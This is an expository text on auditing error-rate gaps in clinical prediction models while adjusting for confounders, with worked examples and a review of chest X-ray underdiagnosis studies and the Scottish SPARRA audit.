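Unequal access to clinics is a form of selection. An audit includes only people who appear in hospital, trial or database records, and whether they appear may depend on their group, features or outcome. *Relative impact of genetic ancestry and neighborhood socioeconomic status on all-cause mortality* notes that researchers can condition on a collider through selection as well as through adjustment. Selection can therefore make group and age related in the data even when they are unrelated in the population.

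The National Lung Screening Trial, which supplied the data for Gaur and colleagues, admitted only people aged 55 to 74 who had smoked at least 30 pack-years (a pack a day for 30 years, or the equivalent). Women and Black Americans are less likely to have smoked that much. The women in the trial had therefore smoked unusually heavily for women, and an audit of the trial data compares them with men who met the same threshold. This comparison is right for a screening programme with the same entry rule, but its results may not hold for women who develop lung cancer after smoking less.

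The effect of selection on a score depends on what determines who enters the data. Pfohl and colleagues find that if entry depends only on features or group, the best score that uses group remains calibrated in the whole population. If entry depends only on the outcome, as when a hospital records more of the sick, patients with the same score still have the same risk in every group, but the score no longer equals that risk. If entry depends on the outcome together with group or features, patients with the same score can have different risks in different groups.

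They list separation as guaranteed in the whole population only under label shift, and only if the score does not use group and selection does not depend on group. The last condition looks stricter than necessary. If patients with the same outcome have the same distribution of features in every group across the whole population, any score based only on those features satisfies separation there, whoever was in the training data. Selection that depends on group can still mislead the auditor.

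In the pneumonia example, suppose that half of the patients in group B without a shadow feel well enough to stay away from a distant hospital, while everyone in group A attends. The hospital's data for group B then include 90 patients with pneumonia, of whom 80 have a shadow, and 495 patients without pneumonia, of whom 90 have a shadow. The true positive rate appears to be 89% in group B and 80% in group A, and the false positive rate appears to be 18% in group B and 10% in group A. In the whole population, both rates are the same in the two groups. Adjusting for age would not correct the apparent difference unless age explained who stayed away.

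Selection also changes unadjusted gaps when a score is used in a new place. *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (2019) gives the example of urban and rural hospitals with different patient demographics. If one ethnic group is older than another in the city but not in the countryside, the same score can have a gap in the city hospital and none in the rural one.

### Using a variable in the model or holding it fixed in the audit

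Adding age to a score changes patients' predictions, while holding age fixed in an audit changes which patients the auditor compares but not their predictions.

The exact score used age, and holding age fixed in the audit closed the gap without changing any patient's score or treatment. If the developers had instead removed age from the model, and the model had no other useful information, every patient would have a score of 20.5%, the average risk across the two groups. That score would be useless, but it would close the unadjusted gap, because nobody would reach the 30% threshold and the true positive rate would be zero in both groups.

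Jones and colleagues likewise argue that a model predicting Alzheimer's disease from brain scans should use age, because age is a genuine risk factor. If age cannot be inferred accurately from the scan, the developers may need to supply it. Training the model to ignore age would make its predictions worse.

Even when a model uses age, an auditor still has to decide whether to hold it fixed. SPARRA's inputs include age and deprivation. An auditor comparing its scores across ethnic groups could hold both fixed, only age, or neither, and each choice gives a different gap between the groups for the same scores.

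## How to measure an error-rate gap with confounders held fixed

To hold age fixed, an auditor compares patients who have the same outcome and the same age. The criterion is conditional separation, R ⊥ A | Y, C, where C is the set of variables held fixed. Among 70-year-olds who had an emergency admission, the scores should have the same distribution in every ethnic group, and likewise among 70-year-olds who had none. For a yes/no decision, this means equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups within every stratum (a set of patients with the same value of C, such as an age band).

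A score can satisfy a fairness criterion within strata but fail it overall, as *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) points out. A score can also satisfy the criterion overall but fail it within strata. Suppose half the cases (patients who have the outcome) in group A are young, and a score catches 40% of the young cases and 80% of the old ones. In group B, three quarters of the cases are young, and the score catches 50% of the young cases and 90% of the old ones. The score catches 60% of all cases in each group, but at either age the share it catches is ten percentage points lower in group A.

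Conditional separation can conflict with calibration just as separation does, because Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem applies within each stratum. For example, if old people in group A have the outcome more often than old people in group B, an imperfect score that is calibrated for old people in both groups cannot satisfy conditional separation.

### Splitting a gap into two parts

Suppose group a has n cases, of whom n(c) are in stratum c, and the score flags k(c) of these. The group's true positive rate is the sum of all the k(c) divided by n. Each term k(c)/n equals n(c)/n times k(c)/n(c), which is the stratum's share of the cases times the true positive rate within it. Therefore:

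TPR_a = Σ_c w_a(c) × TPR_a(c), where w_a(c) = P(C = c | Y = 1, A = a)

The weights describe the make-up of the group's cases, not of the whole group. For the false positive rate, they describe the make-up of the group's patients without the outcome. *Bayesian nonparametric inference for the covariate-adjusted ROC curve* (Inácio de Carvalho and Rodríguez-Álvarez, 2018) uses the same identity for diagnostic tests.

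Subtracting group b's rate from group a's and rearranging gives:

TPR_a − TPR_b = Σ_c w_b(c) × [TPR_a(c) − TPR_b(c)] + Σ_c [w_a(c) − w_b(c)] × TPR_a(c)

The left-hand sum is the within-stratum part, which compares patients of the same age and is the adjusted gap. The right-hand sum is the composition part, which arises because the two groups' cases differ in age. This split is a version of the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025) describes as a way to explain a difference in means between two populations.

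In the exact-score example, where old patients have a 40% risk and young patients a 10% risk, the true positive rate in both groups is 100% among old cases and zero among young cases, so the within-stratum part of the gap is zero. Old patients make up 80% of the cases in group A and 50% in group B, so the composition part is (80% − 50%) × 100%, or 30 points, which is the entire gap. The false positive rates of 40% and 14% also differ only because of composition.

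Composition can even reverse a gap. Suppose another score has these results among 400 cases in each group:

| | Young cases caught | Old cases caught | All cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40 of 100 (40%) | 240 of 300 (80%) | 280 of 400 (70%) |
| Group B | 135 of 300 (45%) | 85 of 100 (85%) | 220 of 400 (55%) |

Sensitivity is 5 points higher in group B than in group A within each age band, but 15 points lower overall. The overall gap, group A minus group B, is the sum of a within-stratum part of −5 points and a composition part of +20. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, and it occurs because cases in older patients are easier to catch and group A has more of them. Both comparisons are correct. The score misses 180 cases in group B and 120 in group A, but a patient in group A is more likely to be missed than a patient of the same age in group B.

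### The choice of reference group

The formula above weights the within-stratum gaps by group b's cases. An auditor could just as well weight them by group a's cases and use group b's rates in the composition part. *Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups* (2026) lists the average of the two groups as another common reference.

In the Simpson's paradox example the choice makes no difference, because the gap is 5 points at both ages. But suppose the score catches 50% of young cases and 70% of old cases in group B, with everything else as before. The overall rates are still 70% for group A and 55% for group B, but group A is now 10 points behind among the young and 10 points ahead among the old.

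| Age mix used for the comparison | Adjusted gap (A minus B) | Composition part |
|---|---|---|
| Group A's cases | +5 points | +10 points |
| Group B's cases | −5 points | +20 points |
| Average of the two | 0 | +15 points |

The same data can therefore support the conclusion that the score favours group A, group B or neither. In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) recommend always reporting the result in both directions, and add that large datasets and modern machine learning do not automatically solve the problem. The disagreement in the example comes from the weights, so it would remain with a million cases. If the two directions disagree, the auditor should report the gap in each stratum.

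### Stratification, standardization and matching

Stratification means filling in a separate confusion table for each group in each stratum. It shows every within-stratum gap and requires no model, but someone has to choose the strata. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) automates that choice with an "unfairness tree." At each step, the algorithm tests whether a clinical score's performance varies with each patient characteristic. It splits the patients on the characteristic with the strongest evidence, then repeats the process within each subset until it finds no further significant difference. This can reveal that the score performs poorly for a combination of characteristics nobody had thought to examine, such as older women with low blood pressure.

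Standardization combines the strata into one rate per group by giving both groups the same age mix. In the Simpson's paradox example, half of the 800 cases across both groups are young. With that mix, the true positive rate is 60% in group A (half of 40% plus half of 80%) and 65% in group B, so the adjusted gap is −5 points.

The two groups need the same age distribution among their cases. As the busy road example showed, matching the age distributions of the whole populations is not enough.

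Matching also holds age fixed, but does so by selecting patients. The auditor pairs each case in one group with a case of the same age in the other and discards any left unmatched. In the example, this gives 100 young pairs and 100 old pairs. The score flags 120 of the 200 matched cases in group A (60%) and 130 of the 200 in group B (65%). Matching is easy to explain, but in the example it discards half the data.

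### Regression

With several confounders, or a continuous one such as exact age, auditors often use regression. To compare true positive rates, the auditor takes only the cases and fits a logistic regression for the chance of a flag:

log odds of a flag = β₀ + β_A × group + β_C × confounders

The fitted model predicts each case's chance of a flag as if everyone belonged to group A, and then as if everyone belonged to group B. The difference between the two average predictions is the adjusted gap. This step, called marginal standardization, converts a coefficient on the odds scale into percentage points. A second regression, among patients without the outcome, gives the adjusted gap in false positive rates.

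Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026), in *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, used this method on their own company's product. The system reads requests for insurers to cover a treatment and either recommends approval or passes the request to a human reviewer. It makes more mistakes under some medical guidelines than others, so the regression included a separate term for each guideline. They measured uncertainty by repeating the calculation on 1,000 random resamples of the data. They counted any disagreement with a nurse's decision as an error. This combines wrongful approvals with needless referrals, so the audit did not test equalized odds, but the regression would work the same way for each kind of error separately.

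A regression with a single coefficient for group assumes the same odds ratio between the groups in every stratum. In the example where group A is 10 points behind among the young and 10 points ahead among the old, the estimated coefficient is zero, so the auditor would report no adjusted gap even though the error rates differ between the groups at both ages. An interaction term, which lets the effect of group vary with age, would reveal these gaps.

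### The covariate-adjusted ROC curve

The methods so far adjust error rates at one threshold. *Adjusting for Covariate Effects on Classification Accuracy Using the Covariate-Adjusted ROC Curve* (Janes and Pepe, 2006) adjusts the whole ROC curve. One of its examples is prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a blood protein that doctors use to screen for prostate cancer. Older men tend to have higher PSA levels and are also more likely to have cancer. A curve that pools men of all ages therefore overstates PSA's accuracy, because some of the predictive power comes from age.

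Their solution is to give each age its own threshold. To find the point on the adjusted curve for a false positive rate of 20%, the auditor finds the PSA level that 20% of healthy men exceed at each age. The adjusted true positive rate is the share of men with cancer whose PSA exceeds the threshold for their own age. In symbols, where t is the false positive rate and ROC_c is the curve within stratum c:

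AROC(t) = Σ_c P(C = c | Y = 1) × ROC_c(t)

Each point on the pooled curve uses one threshold for everybody, which produces a different false positive rate at each age, so the curve is not an average of this kind (Inácio de Carvalho and Rodríguez-Álvarez). The pooled curve is also too low if age raises the test result equally in sick and healthy people but is unrelated to the disease. For the same reason, Janes and Pepe warn that choosing healthy participants to match the ages of the sick ones does not by itself adjust for age. Matching removes the connection between age and disease, which makes the pooled curve too low.

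To audit a score for fairness, the auditor would calculate an adjusted curve for each group and compare the two. But the formula averages over each group's own cases, so if the score works better at some ages than at others, the curves can differ merely because the groups' cases differ in age. The auditor would need to use the same age mix for both. The curves are also based on thresholds that vary with age. If a health service instead flags everybody whose predicted risk is above 20%, the adjusted curve shows how well the score separates sick from healthy people of the same age, but not how many sick patients the service misses.

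### Weighted evaluation

Pfohl and colleagues, in their 2025 work on comparing performance across subgroups, compare each group with a reweighted version of the whole population. The auditor chooses a control variable V, such as age, and gives each person a weight proportional to P(A = a | V), the probability that someone with that value of V belongs to group a. The weighted population then has the same distribution of V as group a. If M_a is the score's performance in the weighted population, the test statistic is:

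T_a = (performance in group a) − M_a

If T_a is zero, differences in V can account for the gap between group a and the population. The method works for any performance measure that depends on the score and the outcome. V can include many variables because a machine learning model can estimate the weights.

But T_a tests a stricter condition than conditional separation. Its null hypothesis is {R, Y} ⊥ A | V, which requires both conditional separation and equal outcome rates across groups at each value of V. In the busy road example, the score flagged every old patient and no young one, so it satisfied conditional separation given age. The true positive rate in the whole population was 67%. With age as V, T_a would still be about −4 points for group A and +8 for group B, because pollution made admissions more common in group A at every age.

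To test conditional separation, an auditor can include the outcome in V along with age. In the Simpson's paradox example, group A's true positive rate is 70% and the weighted rate it is compared with is then 71.9%, so T_a is −1.9 points. This has the same sign as the adjusted gap of −5 points but is smaller in magnitude, because the weighted population includes group A's own patients. The statistic is therefore better for detecting a gap than for measuring its size.

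Pfohl and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with seven known causal structures, training models on 50,000 people and evaluating them on another 20,000. The results matched their theory about covariate shift and label shift. For models that did not take group as an input, controlling for all the features removed the performance differences even when the features revealed a person's group. Controlling for the score gave a statistic close to zero whenever the model satisfied sufficiency.

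In the Californian census data, models that did not use race as an input violated sufficiency for nearly every racial and ethnic group when they predicted enrolment in public health insurance. When they predicted income, they violated it only for the group labelled "Other". Adding race as an input did not correct that violation, but training a separate model for each group did. The small size of the "Other" group may explain why.

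### Which paths does the composition part include?

The composition part lumps together differences in confounders, such as age, and differences in mediators, such as illness.

*Equality of Opportunity in Classification* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2018) uses a causal model to split an error-rate gap into a direct part from the use of group itself, an indirect part through mediators, and a spurious part through confounders. Its example is COMPAS, with earlier convictions as the mediator and age and sex among the confounders. Suppose, as an extreme case, that race, earlier convictions and the other demographic information always match one another. A classifier that used only one of the three would have a 100-point gap in false positive rates, whichever one it used. The whole gap would be direct if the classifier used race, indirect if it used convictions, and spurious if it used the other demographic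 information.

Each part is a counterfactual quantity, such as how much a White defendant's prediction would change if he had the record he would have had as a Black man. Estimating it requires a causal diagram that the data cannot fully verify. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) calculates bounds on similar quantities. An auditor without a defensible diagram can still report the two-part split, but should not describe the composition part as harmless.

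### Too few comparable patients

Adjusting for confounders requires patients from both groups in each stratum. If everyone in one group is over 65 and everyone in the other is younger, there are no patients of the same age to compare. Matching makes the problem obvious because it finds no pairs. Regression can hide it because the model will still predict outcomes for 40-year-olds in the older group, even though that group has none.

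Weighting group a's patients by 1/P(A = a | V) makes them resemble the whole population, but it can make the estimate unstable. If only one patient in a hundred of a certain age belongs to group a, each such patient counts a hundred times. Pfohl and colleagues prefer their own weights, which never exceed one. These keep the estimate stable but don't help when the groups have no comparable patients. If V perfectly predicts group membership, everyone outside group a has a weight of zero, so the weighted population is just group a and T_a is zero however unequal the groups' error rates are. Pfohl and colleagues also tried a method by Tiffany Cai and colleagues that restricts the comparison to the region where the two groups overlap. This is safer, but the result describes only patients in that region.

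In a segregated city, a patient's neighbourhood may nearly determine their ethnicity. Holding neighbourhood fixed would then leave few patients of different ethnicities to compare, and a score that penalized neighbourhoods where one ethnic group lives could pass the test. *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making* warns more generally that conditioning on close proxies for group can permit discrimination against the people a criterion is meant to protect.

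Even when the groups overlap, the strata soon become small. Five age bands, two sexes, five levels of deprivation and three levels of illness make 150 strata, so 400 cases would average fewer than three per stratum. With 20 cases from each group in a stratum and true positive rates near 70%, the 95% confidence interval for the gap is about 28 points either side of the estimate. Estimates of false negative rates are usually less precise than those of false positive rates, because cases are usually the minority. Neher and Wolfson recommend checking whether a pattern remains when the smallest subgroups are left out.

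Selvaraj and colleagues could extract race for only 920 of 7,166 requests. They had decided in advance that a difference under 5 points would not matter. After adjustment for guideline and sex, the estimated racial difference was 0.3 points, with a confidence interval from −4.7 to 5.5. They rightly called the result inconclusive.

Wider strata contain more patients but control less completely for the confounder. In a band for everyone over 65, one group may have many more 85-year-olds than the other. The adjusted gap then still includes some of the effect of this age difference, so an accurate score can appear to have different error rates for people of the same age in the two groups.

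### Confounders that nobody recorded

An auditor cannot hold a variable fixed if it is missing from the data. If records omit frailty, the unadjusted gap still correctly describes who gets missed, but the auditor cannot say how much of the gap frailty explains.

Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, show that they can sometimes put bounds on the answer. They audit treatment decisions rather than scores. Among patients who would have died without a treatment, they compare the share who received it across groups. This share resembles a true positive rate, with treatment in place of a flag. Nobody can observe it directly, because no one knows whether treated patients would have died without the treatment. Doctors may also have based their decisions on signs of danger that the records omit.

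The method uses data from before the treatment existed to estimate how many patients would die untreated. Suppose 90 of 100 patients would die untreated and doctors treat 50. At most 10 of those 50 would have survived anyway, so doctors treated between 40 and 50 of the 90, a rate of 44% to 56%, whatever they knew about the patients. Calculating the range separately for patients with different recorded characteristics, and then averaging, narrows it.

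The method gives no useful limits on the rate when the outcome is rare. If one patient in 100 would die without treatment and doctors treat ten, that patient may or may not be among the ten, so the rate could be anything from zero to 100%. Byun and colleagues had this problem when they studied Paxlovid, an antiviral drug for COVID-19, in American records from 76 data centres.

They therefore assumed a limit on the strength of the unrecorded confounders. Among patients with the same recorded characteristics, they let the chance of treatment differ by a factor of at most γ between those who would die untreated and those who would not. A γ of 1 means no unrecorded confounding. Black patients who would have died without treatment were less likely to receive Paxlovid than equivalent White patients for any γ up to 1.11, and less likely than equivalent Asian patients for any γ up to 1.21.

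Diabetes, a known risk factor, provides a benchmark for judging whether such values are plausible. A diagnosis of diabetes changed the chance of treatment by a factor of at most 1.09. An unrecorded confounder that strong could not explain either gap, but one only slightly stronger might explain the difference between Black and White patients. The result also assumes that, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the risk of death without treatment did not change after the drug arrived.

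### Holding every input fixed

Adjusting for more variables does not always make an audit more informative. Suppose a model calculates its score from inputs X and does not use group membership A, so that R = f(X), and the auditor holds all of X fixed. All patients with X = x then have the same score, f(x). A constant is independent of everything, so R ⊥ A | Y, X, and the model satisfies conditional separation whatever f is.

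The proof uses no property of f, so the result holds however bad the model is. In the exact-score example, a developer could swap the scores, giving 10% to old patients and 40% to young ones. The practice would then treat every young patient and no old one, and would catch 20% of cases in group A and 50% in group B. The gap would still be zero with age held fixed. SPARRA does not use ethnicity, so an audit that held all its inputs fixed would find no ethnic gap whether the score was good or useless.

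The stricter test of Pfohl and colleagues does not solve this problem. When R = f(X) and V includes all of X, the condition {R, Y} ⊥ A | X reduces to Y ⊥ A | X, which means that patients with the same features have the same chance of the outcome regardless of group. This condition can fail, but whether it does depends only on the population, not the model. An auditor has to check the model's quality separately, for example through its calibration and accuracy in each group.

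If a model uses group membership as an input, holding all its other inputs fixed shows how much group membership changes the predictions. If the model doesn't use group membership, an adjusted gap is informative only if C, the set of confounders held fixed, leaves out some of the model's inputs. The auditor should be able to explain why C includes age, for example, but not the number of earlier admissions.

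### Reading the two gaps together

In the table, "adjusted gap" means the gap after holding C fixed, and each row assumes enough data to distinguish a gap from chance.

| Unadjusted gap | Adjusted gap | What this shows | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | None | The groups' different mix of C can account for the gap | That the score is accurate, or that the gap is fair. If C includes every input of a model that does not use group, this result is automatic |
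| Yes | Smaller, in the same direction | C accounts for part of the gap | That the rest is the score's fault. Wide strata or unrecorded confounders may explain it |
| Yes | About the same | The mix of C explains little of the gap | That no other patient characteristic explains it |
| Yes | Larger, in the same direction | The mix of C was hiding part of the gap between similar patients | That the group as a whole is missed as often as the adjusted gap suggests |
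| Yes | Reversed | The group with the better overall rate does worse on average among patients with the same C | That the unadjusted gap is wrong. It still describes how often the score fails each group |
| None | Yes | The mix of C was hiding a difference between similar patients | That one group as a whole is missed more often |
| None | None | The average rates are equal with and without adjustment | That the rates are equal in every stratum or at other thresholds, since gaps in opposite directions can cancel |

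## What audits found when they controlled for confounders

Researchers have argued most about confounding in audits of models that read chest X-rays. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reported that such models classified sick patients as healthy more often if the patients were female, young, Black, Hispanic or on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Critics objected that these groups also differ in age and in how common disease is. Later studies repeated the comparison while controlling for some of these differences.

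### The underdiagnosis study

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues used three public collections of X-rays: 371,858 images from a hospital in Boston, 223,648 from Stanford Hospital and 112,120 from the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They trained a neural network on each collection, and another on all three combined, to predict which diseases an image showed. Each network also predicted a "no finding" label, meaning the image showed none of these diseases. The networks received only the images, not the patients' demographic details. The researchers used a single threshold for all patients to turn each network's scores into yes/no predictions.

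The study's main measure, the underdiagnosis rate, is the false positive rate for "no finding", which is the share of sick patients whom the model calls healthy. If we treat disease as the outcome, this is the false negative rate, so a gap in it between groups violates equalized odds. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues chose this measure because a patient wrongly called healthy may get no care, while a patient diagnosed with the wrong disease will still see a doctor, who may notice the mistake.

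Only the Boston data recorded race and insurance. There, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid. Hispanic women had a higher rate than White women. Women and younger patients also had the highest rates in the Stanford and combined data. In the NIH data, the highest rates were for men and for patients over 80, but the test set had only 37 "no finding" images from patients over 80.

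Groups in which the model missed more disease mostly had fewer healthy patients wrongly called sick. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that random errors would have raised both error rates, so the model must be selectively calling these groups healthy. This is a fair description of the predictions but doesn't explain them, because anything that raises a group's "no finding" scores overall will produce the same pattern at a shared threshold.

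The study did not adjust its comparisons for confounders, but it left out results for patients on Medicare, the public insurance mainly for people over 65, because age confounded them heavily.

### The objections and the reply

Two critical letters appeared in *Nature Medicine* the next year. Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022), in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, argued that researchers must account for confounders before attributing a difference to a patient group. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, argued that differences in age and disease prevalence, as well as errors in the labels, could affect the results.

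In the Stanford data, 7% of White women over 40 had the "no finding" label, compared with 9% of Asian women and 9% of Black women in that age group. Among women under 40, 15% of White, 14% of Asian and 21% of Black women had the label. Bernhardt and colleagues argue that with differences this large, we should expect a single threshold to give different error rates.

Suppose a model labels 80% of healthy women and 20% of sick women healthy, regardless of age and race. Of the women it labels healthy, 77% of White women over 40 are actually sick, compared with 48% of Black women under 40. A woman with a "no finding" result is therefore much more likely to be healthy if she is in the younger group. A model that estimates each woman's chances accurately will give the younger group higher "no finding" scores, so a shared threshold will label a larger share of them healthy, including a larger share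 of those who are sick.

This explanation requires the model to distinguish young patients from old ones. It is plausible because neural networks can estimate age from a chest X-ray. If X-rays contained no information about age and disease looked the same in everyone, a difference in prevalence alone would leave the error rates equal, as in the pneumonia example. Young patients may also have milder disease, which is harder to see.

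Label errors are a different kind of problem. If doctors overlook disease more often in some groups, some sick patients in those groups will be labeled "no finding". Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues split each collection at random, so the training and test images contained the same kinds of errors. A model that learned to overlook the disease would then agree with the test labels, while a model that spotted it would appear to be wrong. Bernhardt and colleagues see a contradiction here, because the gaps are evidence of underdiagnosis only if the test labels are right, in which case the training labels are right too and the model cannot have learned the bias from them.

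The argument shows that the gaps are hard to interpret, but it does not explain their direction. If doctors overlook disease in a group, a good model would appear to raise more false alarms in that group, as in the heart disease example, but the study found fewer. A model can also become biased when every label is correct, for example by treating signs of youth as evidence of health.

The labels were noisy in any case, because software had extracted them from radiologists' written reports. When researchers compared some of the Stanford labels with radiologists' own readings, the F1 score for "no finding" was as low as 0.76. The F1 score combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, and a score of 1 means perfect agreement.

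According to Lee (2022), in *Diagnosis*, a news article about the exchange, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues accepted several of these points in their reply, including those about prevalence, biased training data and the labelling software. They maintained that developers must address biases in the datasets before hospitals use such models. Their original article had also argued that equal underdiagnosis rates are desirable even when disease is less common in one group, because the patients the model misses are disadvantaged either way. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about whether the gaps are acceptable if prevalence contributed to them, and less about whether it did.

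### Resampled test sets

The critics, Glocker, Jones and colleagues, then tested their explanation in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023). They trained the same type of network on the Boston and Stanford images. Black patients were on average five years younger than White patients in Boston and eight years younger at Stanford, so the researchers drew new test sets from the original ones, with equal numbers of images from each racial group and similar ages and disease prevalence across the groups. They did this for two labels, "no finding" and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs).

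| Hospital and group | Sick patients called healthy: original test set | Resampled | Effusions missed: original test set | Resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, White | 20% | 20% | 23% | 22% |
| Stanford, Asian | 20% | 20% | 22% | 20% |
| Stanford, Black | 23% | 20% | 29% | 28% |
| Boston, White | 19% | 20% | 16% | 15% |
| Boston, Asian | 17% | 19% | 16% | 18% |
| Boston, Black | 25% | 21% | 21% | 20% |

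Resampling removed the gap in underdiagnosis between Black and White patients at Stanford and reduced it from 6 points to 1 in Boston. But the gap in missed effusions stayed at 6 points at Stanford and 5 in Boston.

Glocker and colleagues conclude that the models really are worse at detecting effusion in Black patients. The Stanford results support this, since the AUC on the resampled images was 0.85 for Black patients and 0.87 for White patients. The Boston results are less clear, because the AUC was slightly higher for Black patients (0.90 against 0.89) and they had fewer false alarms (16% against 22%). The model seems to have given Black patients lower effusion scores overall, rather than less informative ones. Either way, it missed more of their effusions, which violates separation.

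It is unclear which of the variables closed the "no finding" gap. Equalizing the share of sick patients could not close it alone, because the underdiagnosis rate is calculated only among sick patients. If the threshold stays the same, adding or removing healthy patients at random does not change that rate. Age is the more likely cause, but the mix of diseases may matter too. Among Boston images without the "no finding" label, effusion appeared in 38% of images from White patients and 27% from Black patients. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had found that the sick patients their model classified as healthy were less likely than other sick patients to have effusion and more likely to have a lung lesion. If effusion is easier to detect than other findings, a model will miss disease more often in a group with less effusion.

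Glocker and colleagues also tested each hospital's model on the other hospital's patients. The model trained in Boston classified 23% of sick Black patients and 20% of sick White patients at Stanford as healthy. For the model trained at Stanford, the figures in Boston were 25% and 19%. At each hospital, the gap was nearly the same as for the model trained there, which suggests that it comes from the test patients rather than from something peculiar to one model. But both models may have learned the same bias, since Black patients were younger at both hospitals and the same kind of software produced the labels. Glocker and colleagues acknowledge that resampling cannot correct wrong labels.

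### Later comparisons of many models

Two members of the original team took part in a larger study, *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which trained 3,456 models on the Boston images. It found gaps of up to 30 percentage points between age groups, without adjusting for other variables. Models whose internal features revealed more about patients' ages had larger age gaps in underdiagnosis, with a correlation of 0.82. All the models were tested on the same patients, so the make-up of the test set cannot explain why some had larger gaps than others. This is the best evidence that the models themselves contribute to the gaps, though it does not show how much.

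Yang and colleagues narrowed the gaps with training methods that suppress demographic information, with little loss of AUC. But when the models predicted "no finding", those with smaller gaps in error rates had larger differences in calibration between groups. The gaps also often did not stay smaller at other hospitals. In 5 of 16 combinations of diagnosis and demographic characteristic, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere.

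Newer models have similar gaps. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) tested a model trained on images and text. The model's underdiagnosis rates for women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by about 20 percentage points. An auditor cannot explain a gap between age groups by holding age fixed, and would have to compare old and young patients with similar disease.

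The most extensive adjusted comparison is in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built 117 chest X-ray models, one for each pairing of nine publicly available image-processing networks with 13 findings, such as pneumonia or a fracture. Each model used the same threshold for all patients. A positive result here indicates disease, so a false positive is a false alarm, the opposite of the error at issue in the original dispute.

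They measured the racial gap as the difference between the groups with the highest and lowest rates. Random variation makes this difference positive even for a perfectly fair model, so they estimated how large it would be by chance. Before adjustment, the median gap in false alarm rates was 21 percentage points, compared with 3 expected by chance. For example, a model for detecting pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) raised a false alarm on 34% of images of Asian patients without the condition and 11% of images of Hispanic patients without it.

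Part of this gap came from differences between hospitals. Only the Boston and Stanford data recorded race. All the Hispanic test patients came from Boston, while 1,082 of the 1,407 Asian test patients came from Stanford. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients within each hospital and averaged the results, the median gap fell to 9 points. They then held fixed the patient's age band and the view, meaning whether the X-rays passed through the chest from front to back or back to front. The view matters because staff often take front-to-back images at the bedside of patients too ill to stand.

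| Held fixed | Models with a statistically significant racial gap in false alarms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 117 of 117 |
| Hospital | 114 of 117 |
| Hospital and view | 102 of 117 |
| Hospital and age | 103 of 117 |
| Hospital, view and age | 88 of 117 |

Most of the models therefore still had a racial gap among patients of similar age at the same hospital with the same kind of image. The fall from 114 to 88 may overstate how much view and age explain, because real gaps are also harder to detect in smaller strata.

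None of the 117 models had a significant racial difference in AUC within either hospital. Lotfinia and colleagues infer that the groups differ at the shared threshold rather than in how well the models rank their images, and suggest that developers examine the threshold for each group before retraining a model. They cite work by Lotter, who reduced a racial gap in underdiagnosis by choosing a separate threshold for each view, which does not require knowing a patient's race. But the AUC tests were weak. With hospital, view and age held fixed, a typical test could detect only differences of about 0.14 or more, so it could miss a model with an AUC of 0.85 in one group and 0.75 in another.

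Lotfinia and colleagues found no significant racial differences in sensitivity within either hospital. This does not refute the 5- and 6-point gaps in missed effusions that Glocker and colleagues found in data from the same hospitals. Each test of sensitivity used only the images with the finding, which reduced the sample size, and Lotfinia and colleagues warn that a non-significant difference is not evidence of equal performance.

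### Scotland's admission score

The audit of SPARRA covered about 4.3 million people. Thoma and colleagues took the scores from 1 May 2016 and checked who had an emergency admission or died in the following year. They compared groups defined by age, sex, deprivation, ethnicity and place of residence, then repeated the comparisons with adjustment for age, sex and deprivation.

The audit does not test separation. Its "false negative rate" is really the false omission rate, and its "false positive rate" is the false discovery rate, the share of flagged people who did not have the outcome. The paper also gives an ROC curve for each group, with the point for a score of 10% marked. An auditor could use these points to check equalized odds at that cutoff, but Thoma and colleagues adjusted only the omission and discovery rates.

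The false omission rate was higher in urban areas than in rural ones, and higher on the mainland than on the islands. Adjustment narrowed the urban–rural gap but widened the mainland–island gap. Thoma and colleagues write that the differences "largely remained" after adjustment, but also that age, sex and deprivation largely drove the urban–rural difference. A safer interpretation is that these variables accounted for part of the urban–rural difference.

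The reason the two gaps moved in opposite directions is unclear, since the groups differ in similar ways. About 25% of urban residents and 4% of rural residents live in the most deprived fifth of areas, as do 22% of mainlanders and 2% of islanders. Rural residents are on average three years older than urban residents, and islanders are four years older than mainlanders. Deprivation tends to raise admissions in the urban and mainland groups, while age tends to raise them in the rural and island groups. Deprivation may have had the larger effect in the urban–rural comparison, and age in the mainland–island one. Adjusting for one variable at a time would test this.

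The false discovery rate was higher for people in rural areas and on islands, for those under 25, for the least deprived and for non-White people. Adjustment left these gaps almost unchanged. The results for ethnicity are the least certain, because 11% of people had no recorded ethnicity, and those people were older, with an average age of 62 compared with about 41 for everyone else.

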